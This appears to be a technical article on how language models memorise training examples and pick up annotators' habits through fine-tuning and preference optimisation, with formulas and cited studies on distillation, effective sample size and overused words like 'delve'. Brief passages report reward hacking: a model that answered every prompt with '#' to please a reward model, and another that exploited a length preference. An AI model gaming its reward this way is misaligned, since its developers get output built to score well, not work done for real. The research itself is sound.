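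Models of similar size can differ greatly in how much they memorise. With ten copies of each item in the training data, Llama-3.2-1B recited 64% of the items in Noor and colleagues' main experiment, while Gemma-3-1B recited almost none. They also tried differentially private training, which caps the effect of each example on the model and adds random noise. No model trained this way recited anything in 9,600 attempts, but Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%.

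Models are less likely to recite a text that appears once in their training data than one that appears often. Among texts that appear once, they tend to recite the most ordinary ones. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million web texts with no exact duplicates. The texts that the models learned to recite were unusually repetitive and easy to predict. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) similarly reports that, among texts with few copies, models memorised complex passages less than simpler ones.

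Unusual examples stand out under a different definition. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how much a model's answer to a question x depends on having seen the example (x, y):

P(model answers y to x, trained with the example) − P(model answers y to x, trained without it)

The difference is close to zero when hundreds of other examples teach the same thing, even if the model can easily recite the text, and it can be close to one when the model could have learned the answer only from this example.

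### What survives preference training

Pappu and colleagues followed memorised examples through the later stages of training, using Python programs written by the model Gemini Ultra. A model fine-tuned directly on one set of examples reproduced 17.6% of them nearly word for word. When the researchers used the same examples to train a reward model instead, the assistant trained with that reward model reproduced only 0.9%. The assistant learns only from the reward model's scores and never sees the preferred text.

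Methods that skip the reward model do not have this protection. The researchers found that models trained with a close relative of DPO reproduced 18% to 20% of the set. These were different models from those in the other comparison, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Reinforcement learning also does not reliably erase what a model has memorised from demonstrations. In another test, a fine-tuned model reproduced invented file paths in 55% of its answers. The rate was still 55% after reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, but it fell to 13% with the weakest penalty.

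### How memorised examples reach other models

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Barbero and colleagues point out that if the teacher recites some of its training data, the student trains partly on that data. A developer could therefore end up using a person's demonstration without having the dataset that contains it.

How often this happens is less clear. Borkar and colleagues compared a 12-billion-parameter teacher model with two 1.4-billion-parameter models. The teacher could reproduce 0.33% of its training texts. The small model fine-tuned directly on those texts reproduced 0.17%, and the student model, which was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, reproduced 0.07%. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher could reproduce but the directly trained model could not.

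The researchers think this kind of training leaves the student freer to remain uncertain. Direct fine-tuning pushes a model to give a high probability to the one token that came next, even in a passage too hard for it to predict. When the student trained on text the teacher had generated, it inherited 50 memorised texts, although its overall memorisation rate was still 0.07%. Developers usually train on generated text when they have no access to the teacher's probabilities.

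Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that students trained on a teacher's translations reproduced the original reference translations 3.4% more often than models of the same size trained on the references themselves. Better translation could explain that difference, so the researchers also looked for cases where a model gave the full translation before it had seen the whole sentence. For example, one student produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" from a Polish phrase with the words mentioning the sport removed. Among the reproduced translations, such cases were 57% more common in students than in the models trained on the references, although only 18.4% of the references appeared unchanged in the teacher's translations.

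Much of the disagreement may come from the two studies' different tasks and tests. A football team's name is far easier to carry over than 50 exact tokens of a web page. Memorised information can also pass from teacher to student without the text itself. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teachers memorise random labels, which have no pattern to learn. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the data could predict labels for the rest, in some cases perfectly.

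### Reciting an answer, copying its style and adopting its judgement

A model can learn to recite a demonstration or adopt the annotator's opinion, and it can do either without the other. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating, and an annotator's answer opens with "Great question!" and advises telling her. A model that later gives this answer to the same question may be reciting it. If the model opens an answer about income tax with "Great question!", it has copied the style. If it advises a different user to report a colleague's false expenses, it may have adopted the judgement that honesty matters more than loyalty.

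Recitation, style and judgement each need different evidence. To show recitation, researchers need to find a long passage in the model's output that matches a demonstration and that a model trained without that demonstration does not produce. To show that the model learned a style, they need to find the same habits in its answers on unrelated subjects, and fewer of them in a model trained on the same content in another style. To test for a judgement, they need new cases with different wording, preferably in a format such as multiple choice, where style has little effect. The best test is to retrain the model on demonstrations with the advice reversed and the style unchanged. If its advice on new cases also reverses, the demonstrations caused that advice.

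Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses this kind of test. The researchers traced changes in OLMo 2's behaviour to particular training examples by comparing patterns of activity inside the model, then checked their findings by editing the data and retraining. Values are harder to trace than many other behaviours. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes an attempt to predict changes in a model's values from its training data, with inconclusive results. One difficulty was that the values correlated with how often the model refused requests, so a model that had only become more cautious could seem to have changed its values.

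Pappu and colleagues found an extreme case of a model learning a preference from its examples without reproducing them. Between 40% and 50% of the lines in their Python examples were comments, which begin with "#", and they had labelled every example in one set as good. When they trained a model against the resulting reward model with a very weak penalty, it answered every prompt with "#". They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores, which a search for copied training examples would not have detected.

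Models can also learn claims that the training text rejects. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on factual questions, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. The models often made false statements in their reasoning before reaching a right answer. After training, they picked those statements in multiple-choice tests 4.8 percentage points more often, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Retracting a statement later in the reasoning made almost no difference. Atmakuru and Goyal note that picking a statement in a test is different from volunteering it. Still, a demonstration that describes a bad argument to refute it might make that argument more familiar to the model.

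### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman argues that good performance can require memorisation. Suppose the data consist of many small groups, such as species in a collection of bird photographs. In a dataset of n examples, a group with a frequency of about 1/n will appear roughly once. Memorising that example helps with future cases from the group. Other single examples are oddities that will rarely recur. A learner cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it does best by memorising both.

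In the simplest version of the theory, where all the labels are correct,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples not learned)

where τ is roughly the average frequency of a group that has appeared once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples, and frequencies that fall in proportion to 1/rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that fails to learn them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum, which is about 15% if there are ten possible answers. A one-in-10,000 request in InstructGPT's data is in this range.

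Results from fine-tuning support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that larger sets of reasoning examples included more of the rare solution methods, and that these methods helped models with new problems.

The theory requires a model only to learn the right answer for a rare kind of case, not to recite the example. When labels may be wrong, Feldman multiplies the penalty for not learning an example by κ, the margin by which its label is more likely to be correct than the alternatives. For a rare spelling rule, κ may be close to one. For a moral question that divides users almost evenly, κ is close to zero, because one annotator's view is weak evidence of what the next user would want, and learning that view gains almost nothing. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of the demonstrated answer in the same way in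 both cases.

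## How models learn the habits of individual annotators

A small group of people usually writes most of a dataset, so the model sees the same person's habits hundreds of times in a single pass. The model may adopt these habits as part of its general style. It may also learn to recognise who wrote a prompt and answer as that person would. If thousands of people each wrote one demonstration, no single person's habits would have much effect on the model.

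### Why wording can give away the answer

Suppose Ana and Ben each write half of a dataset, including the prompts. Ana opens 80% of her answers with "Great question!", and Ben opens 5% of his that way. A model that cannot tell their examples apart minimizes its loss by predicting the phrase with 42.5% probability, which gives an average loss of 0.68 on that choice. Now suppose Ana always writes "please" in her prompts and Ben never does. The model can then predict the phrase with 80% probability after "please" and 5% otherwise, which cuts the loss to 0.35. Training therefore pushes the model to use this clue, even though "please" has nothing to do with how good a question is.

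More generally, the best prediction of an answer y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

where the sum runs over the annotators a. If the wording shows that Ana wrote the prompt, p(a | x) is close to 1 for her, and the model answers as she would. If the wording gives no clue, the model mixes the annotators' habits in proportion to how much each of them wrote.

InstructGPT's annotators wrote 89% of the prompts in its demonstrations. When they made several examples from one instruction, one annotator wrote both the queries and the answers. The data therefore probably contained many clues to which annotator had written each answer.

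### A test on three older datasets

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this effect in three datasets written by online workers. For MNLI, annotators read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to classify the relationship. For OpenBookQA, they turned a science fact into a multiple-choice question. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that connect two everyday concepts. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model from Google, for three epochs in each experiment.

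| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Annotators | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the top five | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without annotator ID | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with annotator ID | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change on groups of new annotators, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

The first experiment added a code to each example that identified its annotator. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance. These gains do not include any benefit the model already got from inferring the annotator from the wording.

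In a second experiment, the researchers trained BERT to identify who had written each example. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.76 to 0.91 for the most productive CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA. On MNLI, where the top annotator wrote less than 10% of the examples, the scores were below 0.5.

The third experiment tested the model on new annotators. Geva and colleagues chose five groups of five people who had each written few examples. They left one group at a time out of training and compared accuracy on that group's examples with accuracy on a random set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 16.7 points on average and 23.3 points for the worst group. If the random sets scored near the usual 52%, accuracy for the worst group was about 29%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. That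 group had only about 44 questions, so its figure is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain large drops in all five groups. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

Some annotators write harder questions, which could also lower accuracy. To check this, Geva and colleagues left one of the top five annotators out of the training set, then added 10% to 30% of that person's examples, removing other examples to keep the set the same size. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It would not have risen so much if the questions were inherently hard. But the model may have learned the person's favorite subjects as well as their wording, and the experiment does not separate the two. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that the model depended less on any one person because of MNLI's size and because the work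 was spread more evenly among its annotators.

### Individual habits in newer models

BERT-base is very small by current standards. Identifying who wrote a science question helps a model less if it can already answer the question from the science. But factual knowledge does not determine how funny or rude a text is, so the annotator's identity should remain useful there, even to larger models.

In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets that record how individual annotators labelled texts. They gave each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training, and a second embedding that summarised the labels that person had given other texts. On a dataset in which 1,481 people rated the sentiment of tweets, the embeddings raised BERT-base's accuracy at predicting an individual's rating from 47.1% to 64.6%. On annotators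 the model had not trained on, the embeddings lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 37.9%. On the datasets with many annotators, larger versions of BERT and two similar models did little better than the smaller versions.

Oddly, adding the annotator's ID as plain text, much as Geva and colleagues had done, reduced BERT-base's accuracy on the sentiment data to 39.2%. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, had more success with plain IDs when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five sets of ratings, including the same sentiment data. The IDs greatly improved predictions for people in the training set but made almost no difference for new people. Perhaps only a larger model can make good use of an ID written as text. The researchers gave Llama the same kind of scoring layer that is found in the reward models used to train assistants, so a reward model could also learn individual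 annotators' tastes if something in its input revealed who they were.

These experiments all used labels or ratings. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations, which are closer to demonstrations. In one dataset, four annotators judged the same sentence pairs and explained each judgement. A simple classifier identified the author of a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96% of the time when given the average of 50 explanations by the same person. The researchers had to subtract the content of the sentence pair from their numerical summary of each explanation to get these results, because the subject matter otherwise obscured the style.

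They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each annotator's work, using a few hundred examples per person. A classifier given groups of a copy's answers assigned an average probability of 0.85 to the intended annotator. The average was 0.49 when they instead prompted the original model with 50 of the person's past answers and a description of their style.

Chen and colleagues also introduced cross-annotator preference optimisation, which trains the fine-tuned copy further with DPO. The preferred answer is the target annotator's explanation, and the rejected one is another annotator's explanation of the same judgement. Both are acceptable, so the model learns mainly what distinguishes one person's writing from another's. The average probability rose slightly, to 0.87. Ordinary preference optimisation might have a similar effect if one person wrote an unusually large share of the preferred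 answers.

InstructGPT had about 318 demonstrations per annotator, which was probably enough to learn individual styles. But Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model for each person, and the styles were much less distinct when they trained one shared model with the annotator's ID in the prompt. An assistant that learns from everyone at once, without IDs, should blend the styles even more. Even with separate copies, a model acting as judge matched a single answer to the right annotator only 30% of the time after fine-tuning and 33% after preference optimisation.

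### How many independent examples a dataset holds

When one person writes many examples, each new one adds less information about what people in general would write. A formula from survey statistics measures this loss. Take a trait such as answer length, with variance σ² across the dataset. Let ρ be the correlation between two examples by the same annotator, and assume that examples by different annotators are uncorrelated. In a dataset of n examples with k per annotator, each example shares its author with k − 1 others, and each of these adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the dataset's mean is therefore

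(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(k − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent examples would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For InstructGPT, n is 12,725 and k is about 318. Ouyang and colleagues do not report ρ, so take 0.05 as an illustration. The effective sample size is then

12,725 / (1 + 317 × 0.05) ≈ 755

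As k grows, the result approaches the number of annotators divided by ρ. With 40 annotators and ρ = 0.05, this limit is 800, however many examples each person writes.

Each person can contribute at most as much information about the trait as 1/ρ = 20 independent examples. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of correlated judgments needed to match m independent ones, m(1 − ρ)/(1 − mρ). An annotator has to write 19 examples to match 10 independent ones, 57 to match 15, and 361 to match 19.

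*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case of this limit, using repeated ratings by a language model instead of a person. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, ten ratings of an item were worth 1.116 independent ratings, and 20 were worth 1.123. Repeated training passes add no independent examples, so InstructGPT's demonstrations are still worth 755 independent examples after 16 epochs.

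The formula assumes that everyone writes the same number of examples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, notes that using the average number per person is usually a reasonable approximation. The approximation fails badly when a few people write most of the examples. For CommonsenseQA, with ρ again at 0.05, the average of 84 examples per person gives an effective sample size of about 2,150. When contributions are unequal, the exact formula replaces k with Σkⱼ²/n, where kⱼ is the number of examples by annotator j. The top five annotators alone then bring the effective size below 200. This may help explain why BERT learned so much about individual annotators from that dataset.

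The effective size also depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In demonstrations, ρ may be high for tone and close to zero for arithmetic, where the right answer does not depend on who writes it. InstructGPT's data could therefore cover thousands of separate facts and tasks but contain only a few hundred independent examples of how friendly an answer should be.

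### InstructGPT and annotators it had not learned from

The strongest evidence that these habits did little harm comes from a separate group of OpenAI annotators who had produced no training data. The original team preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and the new annotators did so about as often. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply overfitting to the preferences of the annotators who produced their training data.

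The reward models also generalized fairly well to new annotators. In the five-group test described earlier, they predicted new annotators' choices with 69.6% accuracy, so their advantage over guessing was only about an eighth smaller than on the annotators they were trained on. The training annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a new annotator's choice nearly as well as a fellow annotator would have.

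These results rule out that InstructGPT succeeded mainly because of quirks that only its own annotators liked, but smaller effects are still possible. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so an assistant with some irritating habits could still beat it easily. If such a habit had changed the new annotators' choice in 3% of comparisons, the win rate would have fallen from 85% to 82%, a drop within the margin of error. Comparing two assistants trained on different annotators' demonstrations would have been a more sensitive test.

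The way OpenAI recruited its annotators also limits the conclusion. The new annotators came from the same two sources as the original team, the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and people who do this kind of work through the same companies may have more in common with each other than with the public. But the new annotators did not take the screening test, which had selected people partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers about which answers were better. They are therefore a better check than the groups in the reward model experiment, who had all passed it. The new annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the original team did, so the screening does not seem to have made the original team's tastes unusually similar.

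OpenAI's results are compatible with those of Geva and colleagues because the two tests changed different things. Geva and colleagues gave the model questions by new writers, so clues it had learned from the old writers' wording no longer helped. OpenAI mainly used prompts from customers and changed who judged the answers. Those prompts did little to make the model imitate any one annotator, so it probably blended the habits of about 40 people. If they shared the work evenly, each person's habits made up only about 2.5% of the blend, whereas the most productive annotator in CommonsenseQA wrote 17% of the examples.

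### Separate test annotators and larger teams

Geva and colleagues recommend that training and test examples come from different annotators. Anglin gives the same advice for text classifiers, except when a model will only process text by the people in the dataset. This exception does not apply to assistants, because they answer millions of strangers. Splitting the data this way stops annotators' habits from inflating the model's score, but it does not remove the habits.

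However, a test with only a few annotators can be misleading. When Geva and colleagues left out one prolific OpenBookQA annotator at a time, the results ranged from a drop of 13.5 points to a gain of 8.2, partly because some people write easier questions. Rotating the held-out group, as OpenAI did with its reward models, tests the model on every annotator without permanently removing anyone's examples from training. OpenAI could have done the same with its demonstrations by running fine-tuning five times.

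Developers also need to know who wrote each example, but many datasets do not record this. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used two preference datasets, only one of which, MultiPref, included annotator IDs. For the other, HelpSteer2, it had to use the order of the annotations as a rough substitute. Adding an anonymous ID takes almost no effort when the data are first collected, but reconstructing it later is often impossible.

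Hiring more people reduces the problem itself. The table applies the formula to different ways of dividing the work, again with ρ at 0.05.

| Annotators | Examples each | Total examples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 318 | 12,725 | 755 |
| 40 | 636 | 25,450 | 777 |
| 80 | 159 | 12,725 | 1,429 |
| 400 | 32 | 12,725 | 5,009 |

Dividing the original work among twice as many people adds 674 effective examples without any extra writing.

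The main argument against a large team is the cost of finding and training people. OpenAI kept its team small so that researchers could communicate closely with annotators, who asked questions in a shared chat room. Let c be the cost of recruiting and training one annotator, and e the cost of one demonstration. For a fixed budget, the number of examples per person that gives the most precise average is

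k = √[(c/e) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If training an annotator costs as much as 100 demonstrations and ρ is 0.05, each annotator should write about 44 demonstrations. At that ρ, OpenAI's 318 per annotator would be the best number only if training one person cost as much as 5,300 demonstrations. But if ρ is only 0.001, as it might be for factual tasks, the best number is 316 with training back at 100 demonstrations. A small, well-trained team therefore makes sense for facts and skills, while a larger one is better for tone and opinions. A developer could use both and hire extra people only for prompts where taste matters.

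Limiting how much each annotator contributes would also help. OpenAI limited customers to about 200 prompts each to keep the data varied, but it does not report a similar limit for annotators.

Developers who already have a fixed dataset can try to correct for differences between annotators during training. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, from 39.3% to 44.4%. However, the method may mistake unusual but sincere tastes for unreliability. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) instead grouped annotators with similar preferences and trained a reward model for each group, which also improved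 win rates. This keeps minority tastes, but a developer then has to decide which group's reward model to use for a new user.

None of these methods can detect a habit that all the annotators share. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces some shared habits to the annotators' instructions, which new recruits would normally read too.

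## How annotators' shared tastes become habits of the model

The other annotators' answers dilute one annotator's fondness for a phrase like "Great question!", but not a fondness that most of them share. A shared taste can reach a model through the answers annotators write, but it may grow most through the answers they choose, because preference optimisation can turn a slight preference into a frequent habit.

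### Imitation copies a habit's frequency

As in the example of Ana and Ben, a model minimizes its loss by giving a phrase the probability it has in the data. If 10% of the answers open with "Great question!", a model that fits them well and samples from its probabilities will use the phrase in about 10% of its answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this idea on human data. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices. Before fine-tuning on answers to three large social surveys, three of four small models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough survey answers, all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64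 and moved towards 1 from both sides. The researchers also proved a limit on the mismatch. If C is the probability that two answers match, p the distribution of human answers and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

so a model that fits the population closely must also have about the right variety.

The range of acceptable answers is harder to learn from demonstrations than from surveys, because many people answer the same survey question but most prompts in an instruction-tuning dataset have only one answer. The model has to infer that range from other prompts, and repeated passes push it towards the one answer it has seen for each prompt.

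### Low temperatures favour the commonest option

Developers often make an assistant choose likelier tokens more often than its probabilities imply. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose "Great question!" opens 10% of answers and 90 other openings, each starting with a different token, have 1% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the phrase's share becomes

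0.1² / (0.1² + 90 × 0.01²) ≈ 53%

If the model always picks the likeliest token, the phrase opens 100% of its answers. A habit can therefore dominate even if most annotators lack it, as long as it is more common than any single alternative. If the other 90% of the annotators' answers all opened the same way, the lower temperature would instead cut the phrase's share to about 1%.

### Preference optimisation multiplies the odds

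In reinforcement learning, a model that perfectly balances its reward against the β-weighted penalty for leaving the reference model gives each answer y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where p_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. DPO aims for the same solution.

Take a habit that appears in 10% of the reference model's answers and gives an answer an advantage of r/β = 2 over answers that are otherwise equally good. Since e² ≈ 7.39, the new rate is

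(0.1 × 7.39) / (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9) ≈ 45%

The annotators' preference can be weak. In the standard reward model, annotators choose the higher-scoring of two answers with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in reward. If they choose the answer with the habit 55% of the time, d is only 0.2, but with β = 0.1, r/β is 2. With β = 0.5, the habit would appear in only 14% of answers. If annotators were indifferent, it would stay at 10%.

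The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real runs may not reach. Habits can also keep growing from one model to the next, as creature metaphors did in OpenAI's models.

### "Delve" and other overused words

In 2023 and 2024, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found that about 7,300 words had become significantly more frequent between 2020 and 2024. They selected the 50 with the largest percentage increases, leaving out words such as "omicron" whose rise had an obvious explanation. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the original abstracts did.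 One of them, "delves", had risen in PubMed from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

To look for the cause, they compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For the base version, ChatGPT's abstracts were about as hard to predict as human ones (per-word entropies of 1.63 and 1.62). For the chat version, which had been fine-tuned and trained on human feedback, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly easier to predict (0.89, compared with 1.05). This suggests that the cause lies in the later stages of training, but ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in more than these words.

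*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) counted words in text from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Each version received the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and continued them. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the tuned model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although the lower figure is based on only one or two occurrences. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

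Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to human feedback, because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gives a counterexample. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in about 200 requests to pick a word. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 14%, then DPO lowered it to 7% and reinforcement learning lowered it to 2%. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word, so its frequency in the data poorly predicted how often the model would use it for this prompt.

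Open models may also lack the habits of commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted uses of a common Mandarin writing tic. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing, but 10 of the 12 open models used it fewer than 0.5 times. When an open model lacks a habit, comparing its training stages cannot explain that habit.

### Do people prefer these words?

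If human feedback causes the overuse of the 21 words, people should prefer texts that contain them. Little is public about the annotators who rate answers for AI companies, so Juzek and Ward recruited 201 participants from India for their 2024 study. The participants chose between abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without the words. After exclusions, 607 ratings of 30 pairs remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

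In the half of the pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the other half. Some participants may already have learned to see "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Juzek and Ward also think that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words made some of the abstracts worse.

The 2025 experiment avoided both problems. Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without asking for any particular words, and discarded versions containing "delve" or other well-known examples. They then paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words Llama overuses and one with few. The 400 participants were all from the Global South, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. They chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

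A simple test gives this result a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tested whether the rate differed from zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. Its standard error was about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If there were no preference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

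Even a real preference of this size would be too small to explain the overuse in one step. With β = 0.1, the corresponding reward gap of about 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as frequent. The advantage of any one word should be even smaller, because the preferred versions contained several of the words. Supervised fine-tuning, a weaker penalty or further training rounds would have to explain the rest of the increase.

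### Does "delve" come from annotators' dialect?

A popular explanation for language models' frequent use of "delve" is that AI companies outsource annotation to African countries where the word is ordinary. Alex Hern argued this in *The Guardian* in 2024, writing that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked the claim in a large collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. This does not refute Hern's exact claim, which was about business correspondence rather than news, but it does not support the idea that the word is distinctively African.

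Juzek and Ward also found no variety of English in which their 21 words stood out, but their collection had only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in news articles before ChatGPT, so a sample of that size would contain one or two examples.

The rating experiments don't support the dialect theory either. Indian participants disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", although the word is relatively common in Indian news. The mostly African participants in the second experiment never saw the word. Neither experiment included British or American participants, who might have made the same choices. Moreover, InstructGPT's annotators were mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia.

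The dialect theory is possible but so far unsupported, and Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations. Hurried annotators may treat elaborate words as a sign of quality. Annotators also tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing the same pairs to people of different ages in Nigeria, India and the United States, and varying how long they have to choose.

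### Length, formatting and familiar text

People often choose longer answers, and the English data in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons, show this preference. A reward model trained on the comparisons was then used to train another model by reinforcement learning. That model wrote answers substantially longer than those the reward model had seen. The researchers suspect that it was exploiting the annotators' preference for length.

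Longer answers may also be better, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference for length is a bias. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so the annotators' choices could not show whether they were rewarding length or quality. Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models penalise longer answers.

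The clearest measurement for formatting uses artificial preferences. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a training set in which 0.7% of pairs had bold text labeled as better than the same text without bold, and another 1.4% did the same for lists. The resulting reward model favored bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. So few pairs probably had such a large effect because the answers in each pair differed only in formatting.

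How much people like formatting is less certain. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), human annotators chose answers with headings, bold text and bullet points 57% of the time, but this figure comes from 60 choices by two people and is compatible with no preference. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Since models now do much of the ranking, they may contribute more to this habit than human annotators do.

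People also seem to prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt from a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. They then measured the probability a base model assigned to each answer. An answer whose probability advantage over the other was one standard deviation above average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than one whose advantage was one standard deviation below. Clarity may explain part of this, since clear writing is often easy to predict.

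If annotators reward familiarity, the reward contains a term α log p_ref(y), and the earlier formula becomes

p_new(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

where r_true is the rest of the reward. Among equally good answers, this works like a lower temperature. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 to 0.65, but from the average log-probability per token, whereas the exponent applies to a whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 has to be divided by 100. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, which is a mild effect. For an answer of five tokens it would be 2.1. A taste for familiar text should therefore narrow short answers, such as a character's name, much more than long ones.

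### Less varied answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models lost at each stage of training. They had each model write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

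| | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

Other models wrote most of the training answers, so these losses of variety do not directly measure human tastes. Think's answers came from two reasoning models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why Think lost more variety during fine-tuning. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think, so it had to regain variety that Think had already lost.

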